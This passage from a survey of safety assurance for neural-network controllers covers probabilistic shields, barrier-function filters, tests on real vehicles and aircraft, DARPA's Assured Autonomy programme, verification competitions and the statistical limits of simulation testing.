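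Cheng and colleagues allow for an imperfect model by splitting the plant equation into a known part and an unknown part. A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses recent data to estimate the unknown part and the uncertainty of that estimate. The filter then requires the condition to hold even for an unfavourable value in the estimated range. If a solution always exists, the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where a wider range gives a smaller δ.

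Sometimes no allowed action satisfies the condition, for example because the brakes aren't strong enough. The filter can then relax the condition by a slack ε, with a very large penalty in the optimisation so that it uses as little slack as possible. Starting from 40 m and 20 m/s, with η = 0.5, it needs a slack of 0.5 at each step. Cheng and colleagues show that the state then stays where h is at least −ε/η, which is −1 here. The car stops at 4 m, consistent with this bound.

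They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a car that follows others using wireless communication. They report that both systems stayed safe throughout learning and that the method learned from much less data than the comparison algorithms. The method needs a plant whose next state depends linearly on the action, and their version handles only safe sets with flat sides.

### Bounding a probability

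If every available action carries some small risk, a rule that forbids all risk blocks too much or can't be satisfied. Jansen and colleagues therefore designed probabilistic shields. For each state and action, a program computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within the next k steps. The shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available, so at least one action always remains.

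This limits the risk of each action but not of the whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example with two choices in a row, followed by a final step that fails 10% of the time whatever the controller does. Each choice offers a safe action and a risky one that fails immediately 10% of the time. Taking one risky action and one safe one gives a failure probability of 19%. A shield that accepts up to twice the minimum risk of 10% allows the risky action both times, which raises the failure probability to 27.1%.

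*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the controller a risk budget for the entire run. If the budget is 20%, taking the risky action at the first choice leaves about 11%. The final step needs 10%, so the controller may take the second risky action with a probability of at most about 12%.

Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield of the usual kind can both keep the overall probability of an accident within a limit and never interfere with an acceptable controller. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and one that always causes an accident, and accidents may happen in at most half of all runs. A controller that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is not. Each run enters only one room, so the shield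 can't distinguish these controllers.

The budget can avoid this problem because the controller has to declare before the toss how much risk it assigns to each room. If it assigns all of it to room A, the shield blocks the harmful action in room B. For controllers that can't make such declarations, Heck and colleagues build safe shields from logs of past behaviour. They add one recorded choice at a time and keep it only if the worst controller the shield permits would still meet the limit. These shields allow more actions than a purely pessimistic one but can need a lot of data.

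### Objections and what has eased them

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are safe in which state. However, the model can be coarse, since it needs to cover only what matters for safety.

An error in such a model can still make the shield's guarantee false or the shield too cautious. If the braking car's shield is built for a deceleration of 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 6 m/s², it wrongly accepts the start at 40 m and 18 m/s, from which the car can stop at best 4 m away. If the shield is built for 6 m/s² as a precaution, it classifies that start as unrecoverable even on a dry road, where the car could stop 10 m away.

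Researchers have tried to learn the model from data. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build one while the controller is learning. Their shield blocks actions similar to those that previously led to undesired events and allows unfamiliar ones so that the learner can explore. This significantly reduced the number of undesired events in their experiments, but it can't rule them out because some have to happen before the shield can recognise the pattern.

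Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead collect data from a simulator before training begins. They estimate a range for each transition probability and design the shield for the worst values in those ranges. If an action causes no accident in 10 trials, a 95% range for its accident probability still extends to about 31%. After 20,000 trials without an accident, it extends to about 0.02%. They choose the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, every range contains the true probability.

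In tests on three small environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, these shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet it when samples were few or moderate in number. The safer shields are more cautious, so the controller earns lower rewards until more samples arrive. With too little data, the probability ranges can be so wide that no valid shield exists. Trials alone can't prove that a transition never happens, so the method also needs to be given either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any possible transition.

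Another objection is that the number of states grows too quickly. With gaps up to 100 m and speeds up to 40 m/s, both in steps of 0.1, the braking car has about 400,000 states. Adding the speed of a moving car ahead raises this to about 160 million. A coarser abstraction reduces the number, but its shield may block harmless actions and keep the learner from finding a good controller.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed computing the shield during operation, and only for states that the system might reach soon. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end, so the shield can use that time to analyse the next choice. The 2022 version lists the limits of this approach. The computation isn't guaranteed to finish in time, so the robot must be able to wait. The analysis also looks only k steps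 ahead, so the robot may still reach a state where every action is dangerous. The method doesn't suit a car that chooses its braking many times a second, because the car has too little time between decisions for the analysis and can't wait for it to finish.

Until recently, reinforcement learning researchers had to connect shield software to their own programs by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds a shield to standard Python training code. In one test, a robot had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. Without a shield, it kept falling in throughout training, but it fell in only a few times with shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1% per action. In another test, only the shielded robot learned to avoid an opponent that patrolled a fixed route.

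A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates the model for grid worlds like these, and TempestPy computes the shield from it. For any other environment, the user has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as a formidable challenge. TempestPy also stores every state explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces.

A shield needs accurate information about the current state, even when its model is correct. In Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest experiment, the learner's only input was the screen, but the shield got the oxygen level and depth from the simulator. A real car's shield would have to rely on sensors. If a radar overstates the gap by 1 m, a shield set to keep a 5 m gap may stop the car at 4 m.

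## Tests of the methods on real vehicles

A real vehicle can differ from the model used in a proof or simulation in many ways, and a radar that overstates the gap is one example. Few research groups between 2015 and 2020 measured how much such differences matter. Simulation still dominates in 2026. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) gives the usual reason, that exhaustive real-world testing is costly, impractical and dangerous.

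### A verified racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified controllers for a small racing car and then drove the car with them. The car steers through a square of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s, with a laser scanner as its only sensor. A full scan measures the distance to the first obstacle along each of 1,081 rays. A network turns these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

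The proof allowed the car to start anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of a hallway and required it to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, enough for one right turn. The team used Verisig, which rewrites the network as differential equations, because they could not express the laser scanner in any of the other tools.

The scanner was the hardest part to analyse. A ray at an angle a from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away measures d/cos(a). If the car is 0.5 m from the wall, turning it by one degree changes the reading of a ray pointing straight at the wall by less than a tenth of a millimetre, but can change the reading of a ray at 80 degrees from 2.88 m to 3.20 m. A slightly uncertain heading can therefore make the network's inputs very uncertain. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls. The tool has to follow both possibilities, and the number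 of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

The team therefore trained 16 networks that read only 21, 41 or 61 rays, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. To keep the enclosures tight, the team cut the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or narrower if that failed.

Verisig completed the proof for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. For one of the two networks with 41 rays, it finished 98 of the proof's 100 pieces. It proved nothing for the other, or for the two networks with 61 rays. Each piece took an average of 1 to 2.4 hours with 21 rays and 3.3 hours with 41. A whole proof for 21 rays needed roughly 42 to 115 hours of computing, although an 80-core machine could work on many pieces at once. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time.

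Ivanov and colleagues then used each of the twelve 21-ray networks to drive the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions. They ran each network ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. The table groups the networks by training algorithm and by whether Verisig had completed a proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
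|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Faulty laser readings caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, so the network steers as if part of the wall were missing. Some of these faults remained even with the surfaces covered. The team reproduced the effect in simulation by deleting five random rays near the turn. Four networks tested this way stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the unmodified hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs.

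With the hallway's surfaces covered, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the unverified ones in 45 of 50, which is practically the same rate. These counts support a weaker claim than the one Ivanov and colleagues make, that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the real environment resembles the model. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety much better than verification did. The two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs.

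How hard a network was to verify may still be informative. All five verified TD3 networks passed with the widest pieces, while the two verified DDPG networks needed pieces of 0.2 cm, a sign that their steering reacted strongly to small changes. There are too few networks, though, to separate this from the effect of the training algorithm. The team also tried and failed to train a network that could cope with the missing rays.

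### From simulation to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* tests whether falsification results carry over to a physical car, as the racing-car study did for proofs. Its research team believed it was the first study of its kind. They used a full-size Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source self-driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, and a detailed digital copy of a test site in Concord, California.

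In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A Scenic program varied three numbers: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they wait. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. Since the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, a violation in front of the car is close to a collision.

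VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% violated the requirement. The team picked seven cases to test on the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but were close to failing cases, and two that had passed and were surrounded by safe cases. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs that violated the requirement |
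|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robustly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs from unsafe cases were also unsafe, and 93.3% of the runs from safe cases were also safe. In one run the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. These percentages are a good result for finding dangerous tests, since a random choice among the simulated cases would rarely have included a failure. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because even if the 15 runs from safe cases were independent, one violation among them would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 32%.

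Individual runs often differed greatly from the simulation. In one marginal case, the smallest distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m on the track. In another case, distances ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs of the same test. These differences arose partly because the platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. The car's starting position also varied with GPS errors, its sensors received different data from the simulated ones, and Apollo ran on different hardware.

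To remove the timing errors, the researchers measured the dummy's actual movements in four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is 1 if two otherwise identical paths differ by 1 m at a single point or if one runs 1 s behind the other. The average distance between the track and simulated paths was 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope well. Five simulations with identical settings also differed from one another, by 1.1 to 3.7. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

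The researchers also replayed the six unsafe runs to look for causes. In four, Apollo's planner seems to have switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and driving on. In one, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision appears to have been caused by a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. A search confined to misclassified images would probably have missed most of these failures.

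The comparison covers one intersection and one kind of encounter. It leaves out a second group of simulated failures, in which pedestrians started late, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. Setup took about eight people half a day, and the runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each, took another half day.

A proof can reveal some mismatches before a vehicle is tested. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of a neural-network-controlled car on a single highway lane never collides, however long the trip. They also found, while working on the proof, that the simulator supplied for the case study did not match its written specification.

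### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A hand-written controller then steers using these estimates. The results in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* come from the realistic flight simulator X-Plane, not from a physical aircraft.

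Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The researchers let it start up to 8 m away and up to 30 degrees off course. It had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. They also varied the clouds, rain and time of day. Boeing did not at first tell its partners at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

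The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle, every failing run they repeated met the requirement. The failures were therefore caused by the network's errors and not by the controller.

Plotting the results against each parameter suggested three conditions that caused problems for TaxiNet. It did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. Its performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the image is bright then. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moves across the camera's view at that time. When they ran the same afternoons with shadows switched off, the fluctuations disappeared.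 Few studies from the period tested a suspected cause this directly.

They then trained new networks on images from their own Scenic programs.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly with the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

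The first two replacement sets were no larger than the original one, so most of the gain came from more varied images. The new networks also performed consistently throughout the day. The last network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still strayed several metres there and did worse than the other two new networks elsewhere.

Adding failures to an existing training set did not work as well. When the researchers took the network with the 82% score and trained it further with 20% more images, all from the intersection, its score fell to 73%. With 20% more random images, it rose to 85%.

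The researchers say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment. The same simulator produced both the new training images and the test runs, so the improvement may be smaller on a real runway.

### Run-time monitors in flight

The racing car and the Lincoln made 263 runs in total. The racing car made 240 of these, which add up to at most 28 minutes of driving. No shield overrode the network in either study, so these few tests provide less evidence about shielding than about the other two approaches. Automatic overrides have a long record in aviation, but flights that combined one with a neural network came later. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces research on automatic collision avoidance from F-16 fighters to small drones and quadrotors.

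Boeing built one such network to steer an aircraft around another and back to its route. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, report that it succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the other aircraft was already too close at the start. The network gives the ordinary autopilot a series of waypoints instead of moving the rudder, so a monitor can check the whole plan before the aircraft follows it. Boeing demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna Caravan in 2021, but Osipychev and colleagues say it fails too often to be used without an additional safety layer.

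Collins Aerospace developed that layer. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a conventional planner that prepares a second plan and a monitor that predicts where both aircraft will go and chooses between the two plans. The test scenarios included a deliberately defective network. The abstract of another Cofer talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, confirms that the combination flew, but neither source reports how often interventions succeeded.

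Cofer also describes a later analysis of Boeing's network with the verification tool Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the network always turns the aircraft away from another that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) published more detailed measurements in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They flew quadrotors in a cage to imitate a spacecraft circling another and inspecting 99 points on its surface. A barrier-function filter, similar to that of Cheng and colleagues, made the smallest correction that would keep the craft within speed limits and at least 10 m from its target (about 15 cm at the scale of the cage).

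To test the filter, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the network with a conventional controller that headed straight for a collision. At first, the filter received only the position of a simulated spacecraft, which the quadrotor tried to follow. The simulated craft kept to the 10 m limit, but the quadrotor drifted across it. The team then gave the filter the quadrotor's measured position, and both craft crossed the limit before settling around it. The filter pushes a craft that has crossed the limit back towards it, so it prevented the collision but did not fully enforce the distance.

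The trials with a neural network showed two other problems. In the simulation that the quadrotor followed, the filter often slowed the craft, which used less fuel but missed some of the inspection points. When the network received measured positions instead, its thrust commands fluctuated rapidly and the quadrotor drifted towards the wall of the cage, whether or not the spacecraft filter was on. That filter had no constraint for the wall, so a separate safety system on the quadrotor had to intervene. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using robust barrier functions, which allow for disturbances, to prevent violations of the distance limit, but they did not test them in flight.

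## Research groups, funding and shared benchmarks

Testing a safety proof on an aircraft requires collaboration between people who can write the proof and people with an aircraft to test it on. Around 2015, the two groups worked in different fields, which published in different venues and expected different kinds of results.

| Field | Typical venues | What counted as a result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
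| Formal methods and hybrid systems | Computer Aided Verification; Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control | A proof or a counterexample | Reluplex, Verisig |
| Control theory | IEEE Conference on Decision and Control | A stability theorem or a bound | Reach-SDP |
| Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICLR, AAAI | An error rate or a learning curve | Adversarial examples, VIPER |
| Aerospace and car engineering | Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics; Intelligent Vehicles Symposium | A failure rate or a set of failing test runs | Compressed ACAS Xu tables, Sim-ATAV |

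Some teams worked across these fields. Specialists in logic solvers developed Reluplex with Julian and Kochenderfer, who had built the ACAS Xu networks, so the tool had a realistic test case from the start. Tuncali and colleagues' work on barrier certificates had co-authors from Toyota.

More often, two fields worked on the same idea separately. Xiang and colleagues describe two ways of overriding a controller, one from each field. Bak and colleagues, from formal methods, computed reachable sets within tens of milliseconds while the system ran, which let a Simplex module leave the complex controller in charge for longer. Saunders and colleagues, from machine learning, had a person watch a learning program and block its dangerous actions, then trained a classifier on those decisions to replace the person. Bak's method needs equations of motion and gives a guarantee that applies to those equations,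 while Saunders's needs only a patient supervisor and is supported by experiments in which the classifier prevented harmful actions.

Control theorists were proving theorems about neural controllers long before 2015. In the adaptive control papers that Xiang and colleagues summarise, a network adjusts its weights during operation. The designer chooses the update rule so that they can prove that all signals stay bounded and that the tracking error shrinks to a small range. Many of these networks use radial basis functions, which respond most strongly near a chosen point. This approach was little help to someone given a finished network that other people had trained for performance.

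Machine-learning results about adversarial inputs could be short-lived. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe how defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, worked against known attacks until other researchers designed stronger ones that defeated it. A proof would have ruled out the stronger attacks too, at least for the inputs it covered.

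### What the literature reviews counted

Zhang and Li searched six digital libraries for work published between January 2011 and November 2018. They retrieved 1,046 papers, or 950 without duplicates, and kept 27 after reading titles, abstracts, introductions and conclusions. They found another 56, two-thirds of the final 83, in the reference lists of those papers. The search probably missed these because the fields used different words for similar problems. The search terms included "deep learning", "verification" and "safety", but not "falsification", "reachability" or "reinforcement learning".

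Of the 83 papers, 68 had appeared since 2016. Fifty-six papers had at least one author from the United States, compared with 10 for Germany and 9 for the United Kingdom. Only four were journal articles, and 25 were preprints. Industry was involved in 47, a count that includes papers by academics who tested a real industrial system.

Zhang and Li sorted 79 of the papers by their main contribution and left out four that presented only high-level ideas.

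| Main contribution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making networks easier to interpret | 31 |
| Coping with adversarial or faulty inputs | 17 |
| Assuring safety properties | 13 |
| Tolerating hardware and software failures | 11 |
| Measuring how thoroughly tests cover a network | 7 |

Only 13 papers dealt directly with safety properties, and judging by the review's descriptions, ten of those studied a network without its plant. The search terms probably exaggerate the imbalance, since they could easily miss control-theory work on closed loops. Still, these figures fit Xiang and colleagues' complaint that most testing covered only the learned component.

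The largest group of papers, which explained single predictions or visualized a network's layers, may have been the least useful for safety. Zhang and Li considered such methods "not meaningful for safety assurance". They saw more promise in methods that turn a whole network into something readable, such as a decision tree, but found few such methods, most of them tested on small networks.

They also compared the papers with the software properties required by IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics. No paper showed that a design covered all its safety requirements, and none precisely defined the test configuration. Nobody had addressed common-cause failure either, in which one event disables several components at once. Engineers often add a second component as a backup, but two similar networks that receive the same faulty sensor reading may well make the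 same mistake. Tests that look for disagreements between networks, such as DeepXplore's, would miss that mistake.

Xiang and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever verify every part of an autonomous system. They compared the task to proving that a microprocessor with billions of transistors behaves correctly in every desirable respect, and expected it to be far harder. They thought safety architectures and run-time monitoring were among the approaches most likely to matter in practice. The group's own verification tool, NNV, entered the first competition a year later.

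### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The US defence research agency DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in August 2017. Existing safety standards assumed a human operator and a system that stops changing once it is in use. One alternative was to run an autonomous vehicle until its accident rate was known to be no worse than a human driver's. DARPA (2017) called this prohibitive because it could take millions of trials over decades. It also had very little confidence in simulation for assessing rare, severe accidents. In his briefing *Assured Autonomy*, programme manager Neema (2017) cited an estimate that testing self-driving cars this way would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

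The programme's goal was "continual assurance". Engineers would build an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence, and the system would keep checking that evidence during operation. Neema divided the work into design and verification tools, run-time monitors, assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate, and vehicles to test them on. Teams that supplied a vehicle, and so set the test problems, could not also develop the tools.

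His schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022, in one phase of 18 months and two of 15. He also gave example numerical targets, which applicants should replace with measures suited to their own methods.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions in the design-time analysis | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 6 |
| Monitoring overhead | 50% | 30% | 10% |
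| Physical trials, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 before | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

The first row was very ambitious for reachability analysis. Even in 2026, the quadrotor benchmark, with 12 state variables and one network, was still hard for some tools. But the targets did not require reachability analysis, and falsification or monitoring can handle larger systems.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme received $15.7 million in the 2018 fiscal year and $17.5 million in 2019, and the agency requested $25.6 million for 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). The sums for its explainable AI programme were similar, which suggests that DARPA gave the two problems similar weight. The research institute SRI received $2.02 million from Assured Autonomy, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*.

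The money reached many of the groups behind the methods and tests in earlier sections. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three collaborations in the first phase:

- The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on aircraft taxiing. In a live test, a small aircraft detected an obstacle and steered around it, and it stopped when something obscured its camera.
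- HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. They combined computer-checked proofs about a model with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from it, much as justified speculative control does.
- Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania, home of NNV and Verisig, worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor.

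DARPA did not report the number of runs or failures in these demonstrations, so they are better evidence that the tools could run on real vehicles than that the vehicles were safe. Neema said that important work remained before the technology could be considered for deployment.

Acknowledgements also link the Assured Autonomy programme to the first competition for closed-loop systems with neural-network controllers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues thanked the programme, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, and the US National Science Foundation, which had provided one grant. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a neural-network verification competition among the ways the programme built a research community.

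The work was not secret, although the military funded it. Neema required unclassified vehicles and test problems that every team could use, and in *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA promised publicly available tools for commercial as well as defence use. The funding influenced the choice of problems, which centred on air, land and underwater vehicles rather than, for example, insulin pumps. In 2022, DARPA invited proposals for a new programme that would build symbolic reasoning into machine learning.

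### Competitions without winners

The closed-loop competition began in 2019 as a category at the ARCH workshop, a meeting on the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues called it a "friendly competition" and did not rank the tools, because the problems were too varied and the category was new. They wanted to show which kinds of problems each tool could handle. Developers ran the tools on their own computers. The organisers published the code and arranged an independent check that others could repeat the results.

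Anyone could register for the online forum where participants chose the benchmarks, but most of the five problems came from the competitors. Three came from papers by Sherlock's developers, and the organisers, who also build NNV, had trained the cruise-control networks. The cart-pole problem came from a public collection by OpenAI. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledged that the selection might favour some tools. The tools were not ranked, so any such advantage mattered less, and developers had little reason to hide a failure.

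VNN-COMP, the separate competition for networks in isolation, also had no ranking when it began in 2020, but its organisers now name a winner every year. The two events share some organisers. For example, Tobias Ladner of the Technical University of Munich co-wrote both Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, and the 2026 report on VNN-COMP.

The closed-loop group has stayed small. Its report had seven authors in 2019, twelve in 2022 and six, from four universities, in 2023 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). With so few people to propose and maintain problems, some have unsurprisingly been in use for years. The cruise control and simple car problems date from 2019, and VNN-COMP still uses the ACAS Xu properties from 2017.

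Reusing problems makes progress easy to measure. For example, the speedup on cruise control since 2019 is visible only because the problem has barely changed. Shared problems also encouraged common file formats. In 2019 the organisers supplied networks in the exchange format ONNX so that groups would not have to translate them by hand. But developers know the problems in advance and can tune their tools to them, so a faster time on an old benchmark may not carry over to a new system.

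The choice of problems also determines which improvements are visible. The 2019 benchmarks covered only fixed time horizons, so a proof for unlimited time would have earned no extra credit. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted that none of the tools attempted such a proof and suggested it as future work. The problems also had exact equations and no cameras, so a tool could do well on all of them and still miss sensor faults like those that made the verified racing car crash.

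### Standards and certification

Safety standards offered little help with neural networks in 2019. IEC 61508 strongly recommends formal methods for software with the most demanding safety requirements. But Zhang and Li concluded that engineers could not use it to verify neural control software, because it does not recommend AI in such software. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, requires a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence. A newer extension, SOTIF, addressed hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, but it covered only driver assistance and partial automation.

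The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a practice for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. Like the Simplex architecture, it surrounds a complex function with monitors and a trusted backup. ASTM revised the practice in 2021 and extended it to aircraft in general.

In March 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean published a report on design assurance for neural networks, which focused on how engineers develop them. They proposed adding checks on the training data, the training process and the trained network to the usual steps of software development. Car-software researchers had earlier suggested a similar combination, which Zhang and Li describe as a "W-model". EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them.

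In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and list evidence for certification among the open challenges. Their report came out of a 2024 workshop for formal-methods researchers and specialists in robots and software agents. The formal-methods researchers often lacked industrial-scale examples, and the robot and agent specialists often did not know what formal methods could do. One example they discussed was an underwater vehicle from Assured Autonomy. Researchers had verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, along with some aspects of the closed loop, but other parts of its safety argument relied on simulation and run-time monitoring.

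## What each method left to the others

The underwater vehicle's safety argument had to combine proofs, simulation and monitoring because no single method covered the whole system. The table compares the methods as of around 2020.

| | Falsification | Network-only verification | Closed-loop reachability | Barrier certificates | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model required | A simulator | The network's weights | The weights and the plant's equations | The weights and the plant's equations | A model of the plant, but not of the network |
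| Guarantee given | None, but each counterexample is a real run of the simulator | Every input in a set gives a permitted output | No run of the model from the starting set is unsafe | No run of the model from the starting set is unsafe | Every action keeps the model in its recoverable set |
| Horizon | Length of one simulation | A single network output | Fixed, usually seconds | Unlimited | Unlimited while the shield is on, or a few steps for some probabilistic shields |
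| Size handled | Driving and flight simulators with image networks | 300 neurons for ranges of flight situations, over 100 million parameters for small changes to one image | Up to 12 state variables or 500 neurons, but not both together | 1,000 neurons with 2 state variables | A network of any size, but only a small plant model |
| Camera input | Rendered images | Altered versions of a given image | None | None | Needs another component to extract the state |
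| Meaning of "no answer" | The search ended, and the system may still fail | The tool ran out of time or its bounds were too loose | The enclosure overlaps the unsafe states, perhaps only because it is loose | The system is unsafe or the chosen formula is too simple | No safe action exists, or the model is too cautious |

In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) did not say which methods were most suitable or scalable, because the field lacked the standard models and specifications needed for a fair comparison.

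### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 runs independently at random from the conditions a car will meet, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, n such runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that probability is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

After n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is roughly 3/n. Showing that at most one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure, or more than 340 years of computing at one hour per simulation. The limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled, so failure-free runs in daylight provide no limit for driving at night.

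A search steered by an optimiser gives no such limit, because it chooses each run in response to earlier ones. In the earlier example with a 3 m requirement, a search that started at 16 m/s and accepted only lower robustness values never got past 17 m/s. Repeating that search 3,000 times would find no violation, even though the car violates the requirement from 19 m/s. A good optimiser would probably find an easy failure, so its fruitless search is some evidence of safety. Quantifying that evidence requires a statistical model of the untested inputs, and Part-X's estimate for the five cars showed that such a model can miss a tiny violating region.

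Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a purely statistical case for safety is intractable, because it would take too much driving and even a slight modification to the system would mean collecting all the evidence again. They cite the fatal accidents of Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's self-driving car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. A shield's proof, by contrast, still holds after the network is retrained.

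### Systems too large to enclose

A falsification tool only has to run the network. In a 30-second simulation with ten control steps per second, it runs it 300 times, which is feasible even for a network with millions of parameters. A reachability tool has to bound the network's output over a whole set of states at every step, and any looseness in the bound carries over to the next step.

Verification could handle much larger networks on their own than in a closed loop with a plant. According to Tran, Xiang and Johnson, closed-loop proofs with star sets covered controllers of 50 to 200 neurons. For networks without a plant, one tool could handle up to 50,000 neurons, and star sets had been extended to image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters. The three concluded that verification could not yet handle closed loops that include perception, and that this made falsification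 methods such as Dreossi and colleagues' compositional one important. As of 2026, the closed-loop competition still has no controller with more than a thousand neurons.

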